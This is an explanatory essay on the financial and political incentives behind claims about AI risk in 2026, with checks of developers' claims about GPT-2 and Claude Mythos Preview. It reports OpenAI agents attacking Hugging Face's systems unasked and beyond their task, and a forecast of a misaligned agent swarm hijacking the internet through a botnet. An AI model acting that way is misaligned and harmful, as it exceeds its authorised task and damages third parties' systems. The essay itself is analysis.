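# Incentives behind claims about AI risk: what developers and critics gain, and how to weigh what they say

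## Who makes claims about AI risk, and what can each gain or lose?

Much of what the public knows about the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems comes from the companies that build and sell them. These companies, called frontier developers, largely decide which test results to publish and which accidents to describe. Several also warn that their products may be dangerous and may even pose an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Chipmakers, campaigners, presidents and others with their own stakes repeat or dismiss these warnings. A risk claim is any public statement about how capable an AI system is or will be, or how much harm it may do. People have argued for years about whether those who make risk claims believe them, and how much a speaker's stake should count against the claim.

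The autumn of 2026 in the United States makes a good running case, because almost everyone with a stake spoke up within a few weeks. Some of the ground was already laid. In June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. In July AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone having asked them to. That same month more than 1,200 AI workers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for ways to slow development down. Then:

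- 7 or 8 September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, resigned in a post on the social network X. He accused AI companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, dates the post to the Monday; Huamani (2026), for the Associated Press, dates it to the Tuesday.
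- By 9 September: Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent within a decade.
- 12 September: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in an essay. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns a rival developer, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed soon after noon and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the evening, by the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
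- 14 September: President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".
- 26 October: Anthropic made its share prospectus public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, picked out the company's warning that its own technology could put humanity at risk.
- 19 November: Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange after the largest IPO in history, as reported in Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

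Between the essay and the prospectus, ABC News ran *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in which Garance Burke asked what the companies had to gain. Burke's answer was that they had political goals ahead of the November midterm elections, and that developers and their investors stood to make money from stock market listings. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both replies are reasons to think that the gain did not produce the warning, but neither is a denial that the company gains.

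### What each party stands to gain or lose

A speaker has a conflict of interest when he gains if others believe a claim, whether or not it is true. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips used in AI data centres. On 14 September, Trump telephoned him during an interview and the two agreed that people were too alarmed about AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Share prices had slipped that morning because slower building would mean less demand for chips. Huang profits equally from public calm whether or not it is justified, though he may well believe what he says.

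Information asymmetry means that one party knows facts that another needs and cannot check. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that "I hear the same people express fear privately". TPT, a public television station in Minnesota, carried the passage in a news broadcast. His readers cannot check this claim, because they did not hear the conversations and have no recording of them.

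The people who have seen unreleased AI models and internal records mostly work for the firms that sell the models, and many own shares in them. People with no stake in what they say about AI risk usually know less about the models.

The table lists what each party can gain or lose. "Alarm" means a public belief that AI is dangerous, and "reassurance" means a public belief that it is safe or that someone has the danger under control. The table does not show whether anyone acts on these incentives.

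| Party | Gain from alarm | Gain from reassurance | Gain from claims of great capability | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | A name for caution; a hand in writing the rules | Fewer rules; calmer customers | Capital, customers, staff | Alarm can bring bans and distrust; reassurance looks bad after an accident |
| Employees and former employees | Attention; leverage over employers | A quiet career; rising shares | Professional standing; rising shares | Job, shares and friendships, for those who speak out |
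| Investors | A sign that the product is powerful | Fast building under light rules | Higher valuations | Returns, if building slows |
| Safety campaigners and their donors | Attention, donations, new laws | Little | Urgency for their cause | Credibility, if dated predictions fail |
| Critics of present harms | A hearing, if the alarm is about today's harms | Attention freed from talk of extinction | Higher stakes for their criticism | Attention, when extinction fills the news |
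| Sceptics of AI's abilities | A target to write against | Vindication | Claims to debunk | Standing, if the systems perform |
| Politicians | Votes; new powers | Growth; industry support | National prestige | Blame for an accident, or for lost investment |
| Journalists | Readers and subscribers | Readers tired of alarm | A bigger story | Trust, if they misjudge it; access to companies |

For developers and investors, alarm about AI is hard to separate from claims about its capability, because a system that could destroy the world must be able to do a great deal. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes this the centre of his case against the warnings. Investors' behaviour partly fits his argument. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, found them unbothered by talk of apocalypse, which she called "surprisingly bullish".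 Yet shares slipped on 14 September, when investors saw a prospect of slower building and less spending. Investors also now include members of the public, not only venture funds and banks. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares on offer for retail investors.

Developers can also lose something by issuing warnings. Ma (2026) reported in *Fortune* that in August Amodei denied being responsible for the public's gloom about AI, while admitting that the industry had a trust problem. An unfriendly government can do more harm. In April the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and in June the administration put export controls on two of its models, according to Fortune (2026). Neither should be counted as a penalty for speaking out, since the first followed a dispute over contract terms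 and the second followed the discovery of a way round one model's safeguards. But they suggest what Anthropic had at stake when it later said things that the president would denounce.

Altman's sacrifice is harder to credit. He announced on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Nolan had reported three days earlier that OpenAI's timetable had slipped towards 2027. The safety work may have caused that delay, but Altman was giving up a date that was already in doubt.

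Nor do developers all lean the same way. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also trains large models, objected to the slowdown campaign in *The Wall Street Journal* and expressed surprise at a debate "so filled with doom", as Semafor reported. He and Amodei run competing firms with much the same interest in looking powerful, and they reached opposite public positions. Anyone who thinks that commercial interest dictates what a chief executive says about risk has to explain why it dictated two different things. (One could try: a firm that is behind has more to fear from a slowdown than a firm in front. But that explanation came after the fact.)

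Individual employees have the most at stake, and Coxon's interests are unusually well documented. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He does still hold shares in OpenAI, and he gained a large audience when his post drew more than 115 million views within days. Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks are weaker witnesses because they still work at Anthropic. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that the more senior the employee, the greater the concern. But both men said publicly that their employer had no reliable way of aligning the systems it was building, which seems to go against their financial interest in the weeks before a share sale.

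Critics of present harms and sceptics of AI's abilities often both object to talk of extinction, though they don't necessarily agree about the technology. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that existential risk was crowding out present dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people. Her objection doesn't imply that AI is weak. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, describes stories of rogue agents as a way to win press coverage and impress investors, and sees the companies' environmental damage as the greater threat. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, blames the press for an obsession with doomsday that hides the decay of public regulators. He also opens by asking for paid subscriptions. Many independent writers make a living this way, but it gives him a financial interest in finding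 things to criticise scornfully.

Journalists and their publishers can profit from both sides of the debate. The news site Zeteo ran Marx's essay the day after one by Nate Soares, an AI researcher and author who thinks the threat of extinction is real, and used the pairing to urge readers to buy subscriptions.

Politicians have incentives on both sides. Berkowitz noted that, 51 days before the midterms, legislators had found they could gain politically by cracking down on AI. Trump had the opposite incentive. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) lists what the AI boom offers him: a race with China that America is winning, a wave of construction, a rising stock market and technology magnates who compete for his attention. David Sacks, the investor who advises him on AI, has described the warnings as the product of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". When the chief executives called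 for a slower pace, Sacks dared them to slow down on their own. If they did not, he wrote, the call was a bid for regulatory capture (bending the rules to suit the firms under them) or an election-season "psyop". However, politicians do not always say what their incentives would suggest. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump himself floated further controls on AI, according to Semafor.

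### Hype and criti-hype

Capability hype is a claim that overstates what a system can do or soon will do. Criti-hype, a term from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, is criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and presents them as dangers. Suppose a company announces that its software will soon do every office job. A critic who replies that this will be a catastrophe for office workers gives the company free publicity by repeating its claim as if it were true.

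Richard Seymour applies the idea to the industry's own staff in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who warn of extinction are claiming that their work matters more than anything else and deserves funding to match, while the damage AI already does goes unnoticed. He may be right about the effect, but a claim is hype only if it overstates. Anyone who calls a warning hype is therefore making a claim about what the systems can do, and needs to support it with evidence about the systems rather than about who profits.

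### Three questions in one

Public debate about AI risk often conflates three questions: whether the speaker benefits if people believe the claim, whether that benefit shaped the claim, and whether the claim is true.

OpenAI's agents had worked as a swarm against Hugging Face, attacking targets unrelated to their task. In the most concrete prediction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He stood to benefit if people believed this, because he was about to sell shares in a company whose products the prediction makes sound formidable and whose reputation for caution it makes valuable.

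It is much less clear whether the benefit shaped the prediction. Amodei writes that slowing AI down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, so he changed his position before the listing, but also after the attack on Hugging Face and a summer in which, he says, AI had begun to speed up its own development. Either greed or honest alarm could explain an essay in September. Coxon provides some evidence that people can leave Anthropic with such fears and no shares to gain from, because he gave his up and issued a warning at least as stark. The fears also predate the IPO. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Amodei may still have shaded his forecast, but this evidence makes it less likely that the share sale created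 his belief.

Whether the prediction is true depends on how quickly AI agents get better at breaking into computers, how quickly defenders close the holes, and whether developers can correct the behaviour that produced the July attack. Neither Anthropic's share price nor Coxon's sacrifice has any bearing on these questions. Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt". If he is right, that answers the question about motive, but he and the colleagues whose assumptions he shared could still be sincerely mistaken. Similarly, Huang's chip sales are not evidence that the dangers he plays down are real.

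Claims about AI risk also differ in how much harm they predict. Hubinger was talking about the death of everyone, while Amodei's botnet would be a very expensive disaster that most people would survive. Semafor reported that MIT researchers surveyed 272 experts about catastrophic outcomes before 2030, and that a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. A botnet on the scale Amodei describes would meet that threshold and bear out his forecast, but Hubinger's 10 per cent would still need a separate argument.

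## How can claims of powerful and dangerous AI bring developers money, customers and staff?

Anyone who buys shares in an AI developer is mostly paying for profits it has not made yet. According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic's valuation depended on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028 and on comparisons with companies such as Palantir, a software firm valued at 53 times this year's expected revenue. Gerut (2026) wrote in August, in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, that the company needed profits on Amazon's scale to justify a $2 trillion valuation and had barely turned a profit.

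Because so much of the share price depends on the future, a claim about what AI will be able to do is also a claim about what the shares are worth. Anthropic was likely to tell investors that its "total addressable market" exceeded $30 trillion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic expected to tell investors it sees over US$30 trillion*. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a firm would have if it made every sale in its market, and Anthropic counted all the work that AI models could do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, pointed out that this is nearly the size of the US economy. All listed American technology companies together earned $2.4 trillion last year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*.

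Nobody expects Anthropic to collect $30 trillion, but the figure can make the company more attractive to investors if they start to picture a cut of all paid labour instead of an office-software business. Such figures don't always help. SpaceX claimed $28.5 trillion before its own listing, and The Next Web noted that this had not kept its share price up.

### Danger as advertising

A warning can make the claim that AI is powerful more believable than a boast would. Investors discount boasts because every seller boasts, but a warning appears to harm the company that makes it, so it is harder to put down to self-interest. Yet Amodei's prediction of a botnet that takes over the internet also describes software that could soon beat most of the world's computer security. An investor may reasonably conclude that such software could also do a lot of profitable work. If that conclusion raises the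 share price, the warning has helped the company, even though it still sounds candid.

Lee Vinsel criticized researchers, not companies, when he wrote about criti-hype in 2021. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea to what the writer Cory Doctorow calls the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors, meaning the overblown claim that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who denounces Meta for controlling minds supports that claim. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* recounts that Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024, complaining that academics who decry the harms of technology often go on to study hyped inventions that few people use yet.

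In Serazio's account, developers and their staff, rather than critics, supply both the boasts and the alarm, "intentional or not", and even a sincere warning can be an advertisement. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He argues that the industry needs such a strong pitch because its costs are enormous, its business model is speculative, and its bets will pay off only if people let AI into every part of their work and private lives.

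Serazio's own research supports this less well than he suggests. He studied more than seventy AI commercials from recent years and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies have paid for ads that show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter, and their advertising mostly doesn't present AI as a catastrophic threat. If claims of danger do attract people, they probably attract investors, and perhaps recruits and officials, more than households.

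Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the practice "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick report saying that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. That would be absurd, but the risk of fire only makes a truck worse, whereas an AI system that could improve itself beyond human control would be extraordinarily good up to that point. One of Newport's readers raised the oil companies, which knew about the harm their product did and hid it. They had nothing to gain from mentioning it, because a warmer climate doesn't make petrol take a car any further.

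Danger works as advertising, then, only where the harm and the usefulness come from the same ability. Hacking and automated research qualify. Wrong answers and electricity bills do not, and a firm guided by marketing alone would talk a good deal about superhuman hackers and very little about electricity. (Unfortunately, so would a firm that was sincerely worried about the worst outcomes.)

Newport also argues that companies that believe their warnings should stop work and try to stop everyone else, and that companies that don't are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. This leaves out the developers' answer, that a careful firm that quits leaves the field to careless ones. Newport thinks this is a poor excuse, and it may be, but people can sincerely believe it. Karpf (2026) takes a more plausible view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He thinks Amodei means what he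 says but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public".

### Customers, recruits and reporters

A manager who thinks AI will destroy firms that lack it will buy it sooner than one who sees it as a handy tool and waits for the right price. Share prices gave some managers reason to worry early in 2026. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looked at three events connected with Anthropic and found that, around the one on 24 February, share prices fell most sharply among firms whose revenue was most directly threatened by faster modernisation, a result it describes as exploratory. Even if the result holds up, this kind of fear has little to do with extinction. A warning that AI will take a firm's customers is frightening enough, and it makes the product look as powerful as a warning of extinction would.

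Corporate buyers also want assurance that the AI they buy is safe. According to Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Amodei has said that Anthropic's emphasis on safety assured them that its models are less risky than its competitors'. It therefore suits a developer best to say that AI in general is dangerous but that it is careful with its own.

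Claims that AI is powerful and dangerous can attract recruits by making the work seem important. Someone who believes that AI will decide humanity's future has a strong reason to work where people are building it, and a developer that confirms this belief may win a candidate from a firm that offers the same salary. The size of this effect is hard to judge because the salaries are so large. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and competitors offer its top engineers eight- or nine-figure sums. A sense of mission may help a candidate choose between two high offers, but it has evidently not replaced high pay. Belief in the danger can also lead staff to leave, as Coxon did.

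Press coverage is the cheapest of these routes. Bareis, in *Ask Me Anything! How ChatGPT Got Hyped Into Being*, examined company websites, the statements of prominent technology figures and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. The study identifies four building blocks of the excitement about chatbots:

- presenting them as sources of knowledge
- dwelling on their uncanny and manipulative side
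- staging a contest between technology giants
- alternating between doomsday and a near-religious promise of salvation

Journalists and users then spread the story, which makes the audience a "complicit collaborator". A developer can get similar coverage by announcing a model and restricting who can use it.

However, Bareis defines hype as opportunistic exaggeration, and the list of prominent figures includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, scientists who were not selling a chatbot, as well as the chief executives of Microsoft and Meta. The study is good evidence of how alarm spread, but much weaker evidence that anyone planned the alarm to sell something.

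News coverage of AI risk has grown. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) found that articles combining AI terms with risk terms rose from 0.31 per cent of *The Wall Street Journal* in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025. These articles cover privacy, misinformation, fraud and jobs as well as catastrophe, and most would surely have appeared without developers' warnings.

### A simple model

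The commercial case for alarm comes down to a short sum:

value to the firm = pB − qL

Here p is the chance of a huge payoff B, and q is the chance of a loss L that the firm itself bears. The share price depends on investors' estimates of these chances. A warning can change what investors believe about the payoff and the loss without making either more likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is $10 trillion, L is $1 trillion, and a warning persuades investors to raise p by one percentage point and q by two.

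- Gain: 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion
- Loss: 0.02 × $1 trillion = $20 billion
- Net effect on the firm's value: +$80 billion

Investors now think disaster two points likelier and triumph only one point likelier, and the firm is worth more.

Suppose the disaster would also cost the rest of the world $50 trillion. An investor who believes the warning expects an extra $1 trillion of harm to other people (0.02 × $50 trillion), more than twelve times the firm's gain. The investor's calculation leaves this harm out because the firm will not pay for it. Courts might make the firm pay something, but limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they put in, so L is capped however large the harm to outsiders.

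Nobody can collect on an investment after human extinction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) explains how this affects prices. If two assets pay out in the same year, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in worlds where payouts still matter to someone, so the chance of extinction cancels out. A 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore no reason, by itself, to prefer a railway share to an AI share.

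The cancellation is not quite complete, because AI shares may pay best in the worlds where extinction is most likely. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) includes this link in a model of share prices. It also describes a different way for alarm to raise prices, in which people who fear that AI will take their wages pay extra for AI shares as insurance. Extinction risk offsets part of this premium, since it is highest in the same worlds where AI produces enormous growth.

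In the example above, the warning would cost the firm more than it brings in if it raised q by more than ten points instead of two, or if it raised p by less than a fifth of a point. The same would be true if L exceeded $5 trillion, but that is more than three times Anthropic's value at its listing, so lawsuits are unlikely to make L that large.

The more realistic danger for a developer is that a warning lowers p. If lawmakers respond by limiting how fast anyone can build, and investors cut p by half a point, the firm loses $50 billion from the first term and still loses $20 billion from the second. AI shares fell on 14 September, when a slowdown looked possible, as one would expect if investors reason this way.

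The sum also leaves out the effect on rival firms. Amodei's warning that AI is immensely powerful should raise investors' opinion of OpenAI and Google too, while he takes most of the president's anger. A purely calculating developer might prefer to let a rival give the warning. This is a reason to doubt the crudest version of the sales-pitch theory, although a developer known for caution can benefit more from such warnings than its rivals do.

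### What Anthropic's valuation can and cannot show

Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*. Its value had risen to $965 billion on 28 May 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised another $65 billion. The reports of a $30 trillion market followed in August and Amodei's essay in September. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the company had told investors to expect $70 to $78. Anthropic sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million.

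The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at just over $97, up about 17 per cent from the IPO price, on a day when the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

Growth in sales can account for most of the increase in Anthropic's valuation, without any contribution from talk of extinction. The valuation grew almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, against $2.5 billion a year earlier, a thirteenfold rise that Oreskovic attributes to strong demand from business customers. In August, Lipschultz and Metz (2026) had reported that second-quarter revenue rose at least fourteenfold. The comparison is rough because the periods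 don't match exactly and investors were also considering the company's future.

Demand for AI shares of any kind is another explanation. Stan reports that Altman said in the week of the listing that this demand far exceeded supply. Altman has an interest in saying so because he hopes to sell shares himself in 2027, but the larger offering at a higher price supports his claim. Anthropic was also the first company to go public whose whole business is frontier models. Other listed developers had businesses such as rockets or search as well, so investors who wanted only frontier models had no other public shares to buy.

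The timing doesn't support the sales-pitch theory either. Amodei had been warning about AI for years, so there is no clean period before the warnings to compare with. The $2 trillion valuation that Gerut discussed dates from August, before Amodei's essay, and the $1.5 trillion valuation at listing came after it. That drop is weak evidence that the essay hurt Anthropic, because Nvidia's leadership troubles and a backlash against data centres had unsettled the whole industry in between. The first-day gain of 17 per cent is equally weak evidence that the essay helped the company financially.

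### How investors respond to news about AI

Event studies are a better test. They compare how a share price moves around an announcement with how it would normally have moved, and average the results over many announcements so that one company's good quarter matters less.

Real advances seem to lift share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) identified companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use grows. It used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. Around releases from frontier developers, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7 per cent over five days. After adjustment for other known influences on share prices, the gap shrank to 0.9 per cent and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Less advanced models had a smaller effect.

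Talking about AI does not always attract investors. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) examined 526 AI announcements by large European firms between 2015 and 2024 and found that the firms' shares fell by an average of 0.176 per cent over three days. They fell less when the firm named a specific technology or worked with AI specialists, which suggests that investors wanted details.

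Exaggeration can nonetheless pay for a while. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) compared what companies listed in China said about AI with what they invested in it. It scored their talk by counting AI terms in financial reports and having an AI model rate the exaggeration in slides for investors. It measured investment through patents, capitalised AI assets and the pay of technical staff. The companies that exaggerated most had unusually high returns for three to six months, then unusually low ones over the next six months. Long-term investors who visited the companies tended to recognise the exaggeration and sell their shares.

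That is probably the best evidence that inflated claims about AI can raise a share price, but it also suggests that the gain fades once people check. A few months is still long enough to matter to a company that is selling shares. However, these companies were mostly claiming to use AI well, and none of them was warning that it might kill anyone.

In theory, investors who expected either extinction or great wealth would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would rise. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that yields on US government bonds fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. They conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. On the simplest reading, though, the fall means that investors thought extreme outcomes less likely after each release, or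 expected slower growth. Under other economic models, the same fall is consistent with rising growth.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) followed up an earlier version of their study and found that yields rose by about as much around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Together, the two kinds of release had roughly no effect. Results like these don't reliably show whether investors fear extinction.

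Shen's study comes closest to measuring how shares respond to news of danger, but it too has no result for loss of control, the risk that matters here. Shen sorted the newspaper's articles by type of risk and tested whether investors earned higher returns on shares that were sensitive to each type. Only the misinformation category showed a reliable effect, and its peaks mostly reflected news about AI regulation. Loss of control would belong in the category for failures of AI systems themselves, which yielded no usable series.

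A direct test of the theory that warnings are a sales pitch would need warnings that didn't coincide with a new model, sales figures or a proposed law, and a comparison with similar firms that gave no warnings. September's warnings are badly suited to this test because they came with a call to slow down.

### What alarm costs

Americans have soured on AI. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up sharply from a year before. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. Pew found that most Americans think AI is advancing too fast, and that only a small minority expect its effect over the next two decades to be positive on balance.

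It is unclear whether the warnings caused this distrust. Amodei thinks the cause is that the industry has not yet delivered enough of what it promised, such as cures for diseases. He has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the surveys don't refute it, and people have other reasons to dislike AI, including fear for their jobs and data centres near their homes. Despite the distrust, Gioino notes that use of the products keeps rising, and Anthropic's revenue suggests the same.

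Political damage to a developer is easier to see, but harder to attribute to its warnings. In October Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic's listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, as Stan reports. Her party will control both chambers of Congress next year. Her complaint was about finance, not about frightening the public. Republican attacks came chiefly from the White House, where Trump and Sacks objected to the warnings themselves. Developers that warn about AI can thus annoy both people who want to restrain them and people who think they are making things up.

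Gioino thinks the companies should have learned from the airlines, which stopped advertising safety long ago because the word makes people think of crashes. She cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that airlines in the 1930s followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

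The comparison with airlines shows why AI developers should be wary of promising safety, because a promise makes any later disaster look worse. It applies less well to warnings of catastrophe. A nervous passenger can avoid a plane crash by staying at home, but a company that cancels its Claude subscription is just as exposed to a rogue superintelligence, and may lose ground to a competitor that keeps its subscription. Such warnings therefore give customers little reason to leave. A warning that Claude might delete a customer's files would be much closer to an airline advertising its crashes, because the customer could avoid that harm by leaving.

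## Have developers' claims about their models held up?

A developer's warning about its model can make the model look impressive and still be accurate. Other people have now checked several of developers' best-known claims about their models, which were old enough or specific enough to check. The exact wording of each claim matters, because a model can be as capable as its developer said without causing the harm its developer feared.

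### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company said it held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

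OpenAI supported its warning mainly with samples of GPT-2's writing, which showed that the model was fluent but not whether anyone would misuse it. By November there was better evidence, some of it from outside partners. OpenAI reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, so misuse was clearly possible. But the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of spam and phishing. Researchers at Cornell had also asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full model, which OpenAI had withheld longest, scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for a version that anyone could already download.

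OpenAI's fear of misuse was premature for GPT-2 but reasonable for the technology, and people who cite the model as the original false alarm tend to overstate their point. For most of those nine months, propagandists couldn't get the full model from OpenAI, and if withholding it had worked, there would also have been little misuse to find. However, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that several outsiders replicated the model in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but later decided against it. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable.

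OpenAI got attention. MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had staged a release of its own, questioning "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that March and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. Nothing links the publicity to either event, though it can't have hurt.

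### Claude Mythos Preview

Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which made a much stronger claim seven years later. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release the model generally, instead giving selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in existing code. Press reports said that it had found thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, in every major operating system and web browser.

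The security blog flyingpenguin soon called this marketing. Its post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* compared the press reports with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the 244-page document of test results released with the model. The word "thousands" appears in the document once, about something else. The seven pages on cybersecurity contain no count of zero-days, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real). The blog concluded that Glasswing was regulatory capture presented as restraint.

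The complaint about false positives is a good one. If a model reports 5,000 flaws and one report in ten is false, software makers have 4,500 real flaws to fix, but if nine in ten are false, they have only 500 to fix and 4,500 wasted investigations. A company could truthfully claim "thousands" of findings in either case. Human reviewers had reportedly checked 198 of Mythos Preview's findings by hand, which would be a decent sample if it was drawn at random. Readers needed to know how the reviewers chose those 198 and how many failed review.

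By holding the model back, Anthropic also made it scarce. Axios reported that the White House was negotiating for access while only some agencies, including the National Security Agency, had it. OpenAI used the confusion to offer governments a competing product, GPT-5.4-Cyber, so Anthropic's warning created a sales opportunity for its closest rival as well.

The best early check came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against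 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic.

Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower". Neither network had active defenders or any penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* noted another unflattering result. The model was roughly level with its competitors on isolated tasks, and its advantage was in keeping a long attack going.

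By mid-May a newer version had passed those limits, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend.

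Anyone who called the model's hacking ability a marketing invention was therefore wrong. But the tests can't settle the argument about "thousands", because the institute counted the simulated networks the model beat, not flaws in real browsers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer. This is some indirect evidence that AI was finding real flaws in bulk, though Mythos Preview wasn't the only model looking for them by then. The missing false-positive rate would still be useful.

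### The attack on HAWK

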